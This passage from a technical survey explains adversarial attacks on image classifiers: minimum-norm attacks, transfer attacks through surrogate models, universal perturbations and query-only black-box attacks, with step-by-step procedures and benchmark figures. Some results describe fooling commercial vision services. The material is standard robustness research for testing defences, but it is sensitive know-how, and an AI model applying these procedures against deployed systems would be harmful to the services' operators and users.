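They compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five L2 budgets each. The average robust accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool, 45.1% with Carlini–Wagner, 44.9% with PGD and 35.6% with FAB, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. FAB's lead over PGD was much smaller in the L-infinity norm (45.5% against 46.1%). On larger photographs, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in both norms.

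FAB uses ratios of scores to gradients, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it. Croce and Hein show the benefit of this on a CIFAR-10 defence. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%, but reduced it to 2.5% after they divided the scores by a million and tuned the step size. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% with its usual settings.

FAB also returns a distance for each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a separate run for each. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts, FAB took about 12,100 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller budget.

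With 1,000 classes, calculating a gradient for every class takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein offer a version of their attack that aims at one likely wrong class at a time. They call it targeted, but any wrong label it produces along the way counts as a success, so it isn't targeted in the usual sense.

### FMN

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, went back to PGD and let the budget change during the run. Their attack, FMN, repeats two steps:

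1. Adjust ε. Until the first success, set it to the current size of the perturbation plus the estimated distance to the boundary. After that, shrink ε by a small fraction whenever the label is wrong and enlarge it whenever the label is correct again.
2. Adjust δ. Take one gradient step that reduces the correct class's margin, then cut the perturbation back to ε and clip the pixel values.

Suppose the first adversarial image has a perturbation of size 1.0 and the fraction is 5%, so the next budget is 0.95. If the image that fits within this budget is classified correctly, the budget rises to just under 1.0 and the search continues from a slightly different point. The fraction shrinks over the run, so the swings across the boundary become smaller. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that searches for better settings, describes starting with no limit on the perturbation size so that the first steps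 can explore freely.

FMN works for L0, L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 and L-infinity, and needs only a different loss for targeted attacks. With 1,000 queries and tuned settings for each image, its median L2 change on Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 0.61, slightly below 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. The gap was far wider on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, at 1.23 for FMN and 4.22 for Carlini–Wagner, but Carlini and Wagner originally used many more than 1,000 queries. The result shows that their attack is slow, but not how small a change it would find with more queries.

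In the same experiments, FMN needed larger changes to reach a chosen label than to cause any error on the CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Its median L2 change rose from 0.61 to 1.03, and its median L-infinity change rose from 0.032 to 0.055 (about 8/255 to 14/255). A defence evaluated only with targeted attacks would therefore look considerably stronger than it is against an attacker who will accept any error.

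### How the attacks compare in 2026

No single attack finds the smallest change on every image, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several and kept the best result for each image. Their pool of seven attacks includes FMN but not L-BFGS, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool, so the study can't rank those three against newer methods. FAB appears only as part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that they compare with their own set.

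They judge an attack by its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack has a smaller area A under this curve. If A₀ is the area with no loss of accuracy, and A_best the area when every attack in the pool contributes its best result, then

optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best)

An attack that matches the whole pool scores 100%. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles by repeatedly adding the run that raised this score most relative to the computation it required. They used 17 robust networks to choose the runs and 13 others to test them.

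The largest ensembles use 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. For L2, none of these go to FMN, and about three quarters go to PDGD and ALMA, which adjust the equivalent of Carlini and Wagner's constant c during the attack instead of restarting for each value. For L-infinity, 1,000 passes go to FMN and another 7,500 to a new version of APGD that shrinks and grows the perturbation budget as FMN does, so FMN's main idea contributes much more than FMN's own share of the passes suggests.

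The ensemble's optimality matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 test networks for L2 and on 10 for L-infinity. The L-infinity averages were close, at 99.6% and 99.2%. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten perturbation budgets.

At the usual single budgets, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for L2, and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network, where the ensemble lowered accuracy to 15.5% and AutoAttack lowered it to 20.3%, although AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes per image there. For L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly better, by an average of 0.2 points. Switching to the ensemble would therefore add little to a test of a defence at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but in tests of L2 robustness it might find errors that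 AutoAttack misses.

The full curves also show how much a ranking of defences depends on the budget. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Some of this movement means little, because at very large budgets every network's accuracy approaches zero and tiny differences decide the order. But some pairs of networks changed places just beyond the usual budget, where neither network's accuracy was close to zero.

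Every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble therefore can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients or includes non-differentiable steps, and they suggest adding black-box attacks for such cases.

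## Perturbations that work on other models and other images

A transfer attack needs a surrogate, a different network whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker can download or train a surrogate for the same task, then use it to compute a perturbation without querying the target model. Some query attacks also start from a surrogate's perturbation and then correct it using the target's responses.

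### Training a surrogate from the attacked model's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built surrogates using only the labels that the attacked model returned. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a few typical images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the attacked model and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
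4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the surrogate's output for the recorded label.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which is where more labels help most. When the researchers chose the queries with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

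They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design or weights. A surrogate that started from 150 other MNIST images reached 81.2% accuracy. Another, which started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.0%. One-step perturbations with a budget of 0.3, computed on these surrogates, made MetaMind mislabel 84.2% and 78.7% of the test images, respectively.

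A surrogate can therefore work without being accurate. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71.4%. Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, but the effect appears larger in their figures. In a test on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, a surrogate with the same architecture as the attacked network fooled it on 75.7% of images, while eight surrogates with other architectures fooled it on 43.5% to 66.0%.

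*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that perturbations transfer between neural networks, decision trees and other kinds of classifier. With 800 label queries, perturbations made using logistic regression surrogates caused error rates of 96.2% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.9% on one hosted by Google. Both services were commercial, but Papernot and colleagues had created the attacked models through their own accounts. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the Google service was one that customers trained on their own data, not the ready-made Cloud Vision product.

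### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether perturbations transferred between five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. They computed each perturbation on either one network or four at once, then tried it on a network they had not used to compute it.

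| Surrogates | Goal | Root-mean-square change (scale 0–255) | Success on the unused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any wrong label | about 23 | 61–95% |
| One | Chosen label | about 23 | 0–4% |
| Four | Any wrong label | about 17 | 94–100% |
| Four | Chosen label | about 30 | 11–46% |

These changes are large. An L-infinity budget of 16/255 limits the root-mean-square change to at most 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Changes below 2 also fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

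Liu and colleagues compared the networks' decision boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish to see why perturbations transfer. The regions that the networks labelled correctly had closely matching edges, so a perturbation that moved the image out of one network's region usually moved it out of the others' too. Further away, the networks gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the shared region, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region for a chosen label, which may be small or in a different place on another network.

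They also found that the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular. Perturbations can still transfer easily because even a slight alignment matters in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003. If two gradients had a cosine of 0.05, a step along one would be about twenty times as effective on the other network as random noise of the same length. It would still be far less effective than a step along that network's own gradient, which is consistent with transfer needing large changes.

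Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. By their subjective judgement, 76% of the images computed on four networks received labels unrelated to the true one, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. For images computed on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Momentum and resizing

A stronger attack on the surrogate may transfer less well to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting, where a network fits its training images so closely that it does badly on new ones. An iterated attack can similarly fit details of the surrogate that other networks do not share.

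They reduced this overfitting with momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g ← μ × g + (current gradient) / (sum of its absolute values)

The attacker then moves each pixel value by the sign of g. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 over four steps. Without momentum, the value goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the value rises at every step. Momentum favours directions that persist as the image changes, and these are more likely to work on other networks.

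Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, vary the images to reduce overfitting, as is done in training. At each step, with a probability of one half, they enlarge the image slightly to a random size and pad it with zeros in random positions before calculating the gradient. The search therefore favours perturbations that still work when the image shifts over those that rely on the exact alignment of pixels.

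They computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 15/255 and tested them on 5,000 images that every network classified correctly:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Iterated | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Iterated, with resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
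| Iterated, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

The four iterated attacks are equally successful on the surrogate, so a white-box test could not distinguish them.

Resizing has since become a default, but it can make attacks transfer less well. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested it on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, resizing at every step raised the average success rate on four other networks from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. As a possible mechanism, they suggest that resizing distorts the gradient on both kinds of surrogate, but that only the ordinary one has a noisy gradient that benefits from the averaging.

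On ImageNet, the adversarially trained surrogate worked better than an ordinary one, even with resizing. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the ordinary surrogate worked better. Without resizing, its perturbations fooled ordinary networks on 83.9% of images, compared with 29.1% and 24.9% for perturbations from two adversarially trained surrogates.

The best surrogate may also depend on whether the attacked model has a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models the attacker's choices as a game. Letting the attacker use a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. Tests that use only undefended surrogates can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

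### Several surrogates and inner layers

Attacking several surrogates at once reduces overfitting because a quirk of one network contributes little to the combined loss. Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, which doesn't force every network to give the chosen label. With their targeted perturbations, even networks in the ensemble gave that label on only 63% to 99% of images. Dong and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses.

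Another approach is to attack an inner layer of the surrogate, whose features may be more widely shared than its final scores. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from a finished adversarial image x′ and search for a new one, x″, that changes the layer's activity φ further in the same direction:

maximise (φ(x″) − φ(x)) · (φ(x′) − φ(x)), within the same L-infinity budget

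An extra search can increase a perturbation's effect on a layer's activity without making the perturbation more visible, because the budget limits only the change in the pixels. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 left a DenseNet with 84.4% accuracy, and the extra search reduced this to 41.7%. When the search started from an image produced by the momentum attack, accuracy fell only from 35.1% to 30.4%.

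The attacker also has to choose a layer without testing on the target network. Huang and colleagues attacked each layer of the surrogate in turn and measured how much the disturbance grew across the surrogate's layers. The last layer at which the growth still peaked was usually the best choice or close to it.

### What transfers in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test most of them under the same conditions. They use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attacked models include convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, and vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which divide the image into patches and relate them through self-attention. An attack succeeds if the model assigns any label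 other than the true one.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Iterated | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| BFA (inner layer) | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
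| MEF (flat maxima) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS (random transformations) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

BFA is meant to suppress features peculiar to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models share. MEF searches for images around which the loss stays high in every direction, because an image at a narrow peak in one network's loss may not have a high loss on another network. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations.

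Older attacks transferred poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but the best current one fools ViT on nine images in ten. Using more surrogates also helps, even when they are all convolutional. Computing the perturbation on four such networks raised the success rate to 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin. Perturbations can also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. TGR, an attack designed for transformers, used ViT as its surrogate and fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 57.9%. It fooled PiT, another transformer, on 61.3%, well below the rate for VGG-16, so perturbations don't always transfer more easily between models with the same type of architecture.

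In the last column of the table, even attacks that barely transfer elsewhere score close to 40%, which suggests that the adversarially trained network mislabels about that share of the images without any attack. If so, only the excess over 40% measures transfer, which is about 21 points for OPS and almost nothing for momentum.

Wang and colleagues also found that many published improvements disappear when attacks are compared on the same test. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step by using gradients from nearby images, averages 52.7% across the 13 models, and ten of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after it do worse. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to unfair comparisons that leave out strong earlier methods. For instance, some papers on image transformations compare their attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

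They recommend comparing attacks within the same category, using the latest weights for standard networks, and saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them. They also ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses, because many recent attacks calculate several gradients per step. Their tables fix the number of steps but not the number of gradients, so extra computation may explain part of the newest attacks' lead.

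### Transferring a chosen label

Targeted transfer was not as hard as the early results suggested. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 review which found that researchers had stopped their attacks after too few steps. With enough steps, even the ordinary iterated attack transferred well when combined with simple transfer methods. Replacing cross-entropy with the negative logit of the chosen label t improved it further:

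logit loss = −z_t

The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks here too as the surrogate becomes confident in the target label. The derivative of the logit loss with respect to the target label's logit, z_t, is always −1, as *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out, so longer runs of around 300 steps still help. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) confirms that the target label's lead over other labels on the surrogate keeps growing with the logit loss, although the scores of some other labels rise too. With a larger lead, another network's scores can differ more from the surrogate's and still favor the target label.

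In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which use 300 steps, the logit loss is no longer competitive:

| Targeted attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| CFM | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 19.7% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 45.2% |

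The logit loss reached the chosen label on 57.2% of images even on the surrogate, so its low scores partly reflect a weak attack. CFM mixes the features of clean images into the surrogate's inner layers. Everywhere spreads the attack over many regions of the image, in case another network attends to a different part. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that adding this method to the logit loss raised targeted success on a ViT from 2.7% to 9.2%.

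Wang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that specialised targeted attacks generally beat general-purpose ones. L2T, a general-purpose method that learns which image transformations to combine at each step, beats Everywhere, which they call the best specialised attack, on every standard network except the surrogate, where the two nearly tie. OPS is the only method in their table that often makes the adversarially trained network output the chosen label.

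Targeted perturbations can also transfer to commercial systems. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success against Google Cloud Vision on 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 for the baseline. The test was lenient because the target label only had to appear among the ten labels returned, and classes with similar meanings counted as the same.

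### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images. It must meet two conditions:

size(v) ≤ ξ, and the label of x + v differs from the label of x for at least a share 1 − δ of images

Here ξ is the budget and δ the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. They build v from a set of sample images:

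1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image and add v. If the label has changed, go on to the next image.
3. If it has not, use DeepFool to find a small extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. After each pass through the set, measure the share of images whose label changes, and stop when it is high enough.

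They built v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255. The fooling rates below are the shares of the 50,000 validation images whose predicted label changed. None of these validation images were used to build v.

| Network used to build v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
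| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The fooling rates on the images used to build the perturbation v were within two percentage points of those on the validation images, so v had hardly overfitted. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Perturbations transferred less reliably to other networks, and transferred best between similar architectures such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

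Using one perturbation for every image requires a larger budget. When Carlini and Wagner computed a separate perturbation for each ImageNet image, they needed an average L-infinity change of about 0.004 for the easiest labels. The universal budget of 10/255 is about ten times that, though Carlini and Wagner attacked a different network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the result as evidence that the decision boundaries near different images have related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a change that pushed one image across a boundary would have little effect on another. The perturbed images also ended up with a few dominant labels, although the procedure did not target any labels. The researchers suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. Papernot and colleagues saw something similar on MetaMind, where most digits became 4s or 8s as the allowed perturbation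 grew.

A network has many universal perturbations. For GoogLeNet, processing the sample images in different orders produced five that were nearly perpendicular to one another. This variety makes them hard to eliminate through training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes on data in which about half the images carried one of ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation they built for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

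Later methods need less data. Akhtar and Mian describe one that uses a small number of images to find the directions to which a layer's activity is most sensitive, and another, Fast Feature Fool, that needs no images.

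## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can submit images to a model does not need a surrogate, because the model's outputs show which changes help the attack. The search method depends on whether the model returns scores or only labels, but in both cases the main burden is the number of queries.

### Measuring the gradient from outside

To find how the loss responds to one pixel value, the attacker raises the value by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again:

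gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If h is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.1750 and 0.1746, the slope is 0.0004/0.002 = 0.2. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value. A full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten steps of PGD on the larger image would take about three million queries.

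Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made finite differences practical by never completing the gradient. Their attack picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and picks another 128. It minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective but uses the logarithms of the probabilities, since the attacker can't see the logits. Nothing is lost, because softmax divides every class by the same sum, which cancels out:

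log pᵢ − log p_t = zᵢ − z_t

For large images, the attack optimises a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the whole image. For a 299 by 299 image, this leaves 3,072 values to choose instead of 268,203. On difficult images, the attack later switches to finer grids and samples most often where the perturbation has already changed the image most.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on every image tested, with an average L2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Its targeted attack succeeded 96.8% of the time. Against Inception v3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs, but its L2 change was about three times that of the white-box attack, and it used up to 384,000 queries per image.

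Chen and colleagues also tried a deliberately hard case, a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. They aimed for "grand piano", which had a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they searched at full resolution from the start.

### Random patterns instead of single values

Finite differences use two queries to learn about one value. Two queries on a random pattern that changes every value at once reveal a little about all of them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* applies this idea, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker adds and subtracts n random noise patterns uᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, and weights each pattern by its effect on the target label's probability P:

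gradient of P ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ (P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)) × uᵢ

NES only estimates a gradient, which the attacker then uses in PGD. Despite its name, it keeps no population of competing solutions from one step to the next, unlike the differential evolution used in the one-pixel attack.

The NES estimate is crude: with 25 pairs of patterns on a 299 by 299 image, its cosine with the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, which makes the two nearly perpendicular. For a random direction, the cosine would typically be only 0.002 in size, and the direction would be as likely to point downhill as uphill. The NES estimate always points uphill where the probability changes almost linearly. Momentum also helps by averaging the estimates over successive steps.

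NES made Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen target label to 99.2% of 1,000 images, using 50 noisy images per gradient estimate and an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The attack took a median of 11,550 queries, far fewer than finite differences would need to estimate one complete gradient.

NES can also work when the service returns a score only for the top label. The attacker starts from a photograph of the target class, so the service returns the target's score from the start. The attack then alternates between raising that score and moving the image closer to the original, while keeping the target as the top label. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. A similar attack made Google Cloud Vision give "dog" as the top label for a photograph of skiers, but with twice the perturbation budget.

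### Keeping whatever helps

An attacker can skip the gradient altogether and try random changes. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call their version SimBA:

1. Pick a random direction of length one from a set of mutually perpendicular directions, never using the same one twice.
2. Take a step of length s in that direction and query the model. If the correct label's probability falls, keep the change.
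3. If it doesn't fall, try the opposite direction. If that doesn't help either, discard the direction.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

Each kept step takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, T kept steps of size s have a combined L2 length of s × √T. At the paper's step size of 0.2, 100 kept steps give a length of 2 and 400 give a length of 4.

The simplest directions each change one colour value of one pixel. Guo and colleagues also tried smooth wave patterns spread across the image, starting with the lowest frequencies. In a test on one ImageNet photograph, 98% of the waves lowered the correct label's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-value changes.

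They compared the attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, without a chosen label:

| Attack | Attacker sees | Average queries | Average L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| OPT | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| NES | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
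| SimBA with waves | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

Bandits is a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps. The L2 column puts NES at a disadvantage because NES works within an L-infinity budget and so spreads its perturbation over the whole image. The query counts are more informative, and SimBA needs far fewer queries than the others.

Using waves instead of single values makes most attacks faster, but it fails on some images. When Guo and colleagues tried to make the network assign chosen labels, waves reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854. But the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the single-value version succeeded on all of them.

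### The Square Attack

SimBA's steps are small, and it can't undo a bad one because it never returns to a direction. The Square Attack also tries random changes, but each one uses the full budget and can overwrite earlier ones. Its L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose the side of a square from a fixed schedule that starts large and shrinks.
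3. Place the square at a random position. For each colour, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. Inside the square, every value now differs from the original by exactly ε in the chosen direction, unless it has reached black or white.
5. Query the model. Keep the new square if it lowers the score margin, and otherwise restore the previous image.
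6. Return to step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt takes one query. The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 attempts. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. The attack makes quick progress with large squares at first, then uses small ones for the final adjustments.

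Square perturbations are well suited to attacking convolutional networks because the networks' filters process small square windows. Suppose the attacker can change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 strip contains 10. The square therefore lets the attacker change every input to a filter in the most places.

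*Square Attack* tests each part of the design on a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Arranging the pixels in squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign across the square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

The comparison with earlier attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages count only successful attacks:

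| Attack | Inception v3: failures, queries | ResNet-50: failures, queries | VGG-16: failures, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, one block of values at a time. On VGG-16, the Square Attack needed a median of one query, so its initial stripes alone were enough to fool the network on at least half the images. But these networks had no defence, and the perturbation budget was about three times the 4/255 now usual on ImageNet.

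The L2 version moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another, keeping the total length the same. With an L2 limit of 5, it failed on 0.7% of images against ResNet-50, while SimBA with waves failed on 12.7%. SimBA did better in its own tests partly because Guo and colleagues set no fixed L2 limit, so hard images could receive larger changes.

The Square Attack is also useful to researchers who have a model's weights, because it still works when gradients are misleading. On MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes, PGD with 100 restarts left an accuracy of 36.0% at an L2 budget of 2.5, while one run of the Square Attack left 2.4%. An MNIST defence called clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy against a single run of PGD but only 6.1% against a single run of the Square Attack. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce that defence's accuracy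 to 4.1%.

### GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes one pixel at a time. Each of a pixel's three colour values can change by +ε or −ε, which gives eight combinations. The attack queries all eight, keeps the best one if it lowers the margin, and moves on to the next pixel. It uses a surrogate model's gradient to order the pixels, starting with those most likely to affect the margin. If the first pass fails, it starts another.

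A full pass takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 but 401,408 on a 224 by 224 photograph. The results at a budget of 4/255 reflect this:

| Attacked network | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 92.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20,000 | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100,000 | 98.1% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 20,000 | 37.8% |

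With 20,000 queries, the attack can visit only 2,500 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels. On ResNet-50, visiting pixels in the surrogate's order rather than at random raised the success rate only from 54.9% to 60.0%. Using the attacked network's own gradient instead raised it to 86.1%, so a better surrogate could help much more.

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack to date, because they did not run the Square Attack on its own under the same limits. They have better evidence that the changes are hard to see. In a study with 30 participants, 47 of 50 successful CIFAR-10 attacks counted as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 8 of 50 for MCG, an attack that uses a trained image generator.

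### Walking along the boundary

With labels alone, a search from the clean image has nothing to follow. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2017, therefore starts on the other side of the decision boundary:

1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, use a photograph of the target class.
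2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping about the same distance from the original.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise try another step.

The image is misclassified throughout, so the attack uses its queries to shrink the perturbation. Each query only determines whether one random step is accepted or rejected, which is why the attack needed more than 120,000 queries in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

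NES also works when the model returns only labels. The attacker submits 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and uses the number that receive the target label as a rough score. Each gradient estimate needs 50 such scores, or 2,500 queries. Targeted attacks succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

HopSkipJump (2019) makes better use of each label by estimating the direction of the boundary itself. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, which repeatedly halves the line between a correctly labelled image and a wrongly labelled one. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then submits many small random changes uᵢ around that point and combines them:

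direction ≈ average of sᵢ × uᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the classifier mislabels it whenever the first exceeds a threshold. From a point on that threshold, adding (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, −0.8) gives a wrong label, while adding (−0.6, 0.8) or (−0.8, −0.6) gives the correct one. Reversing the last two changes and averaging all four gives (0.7, −0.1), which points almost straight across the boundary. HopSkipJump moves in this direction, further into the wrongly labelled region, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image. It repeats the estimate there.

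### Searching over rays

Another way to get a number from labels is to measure how far the image can move in a given direction before its label changes. For a direction v, this distance is

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·v has a wrong label

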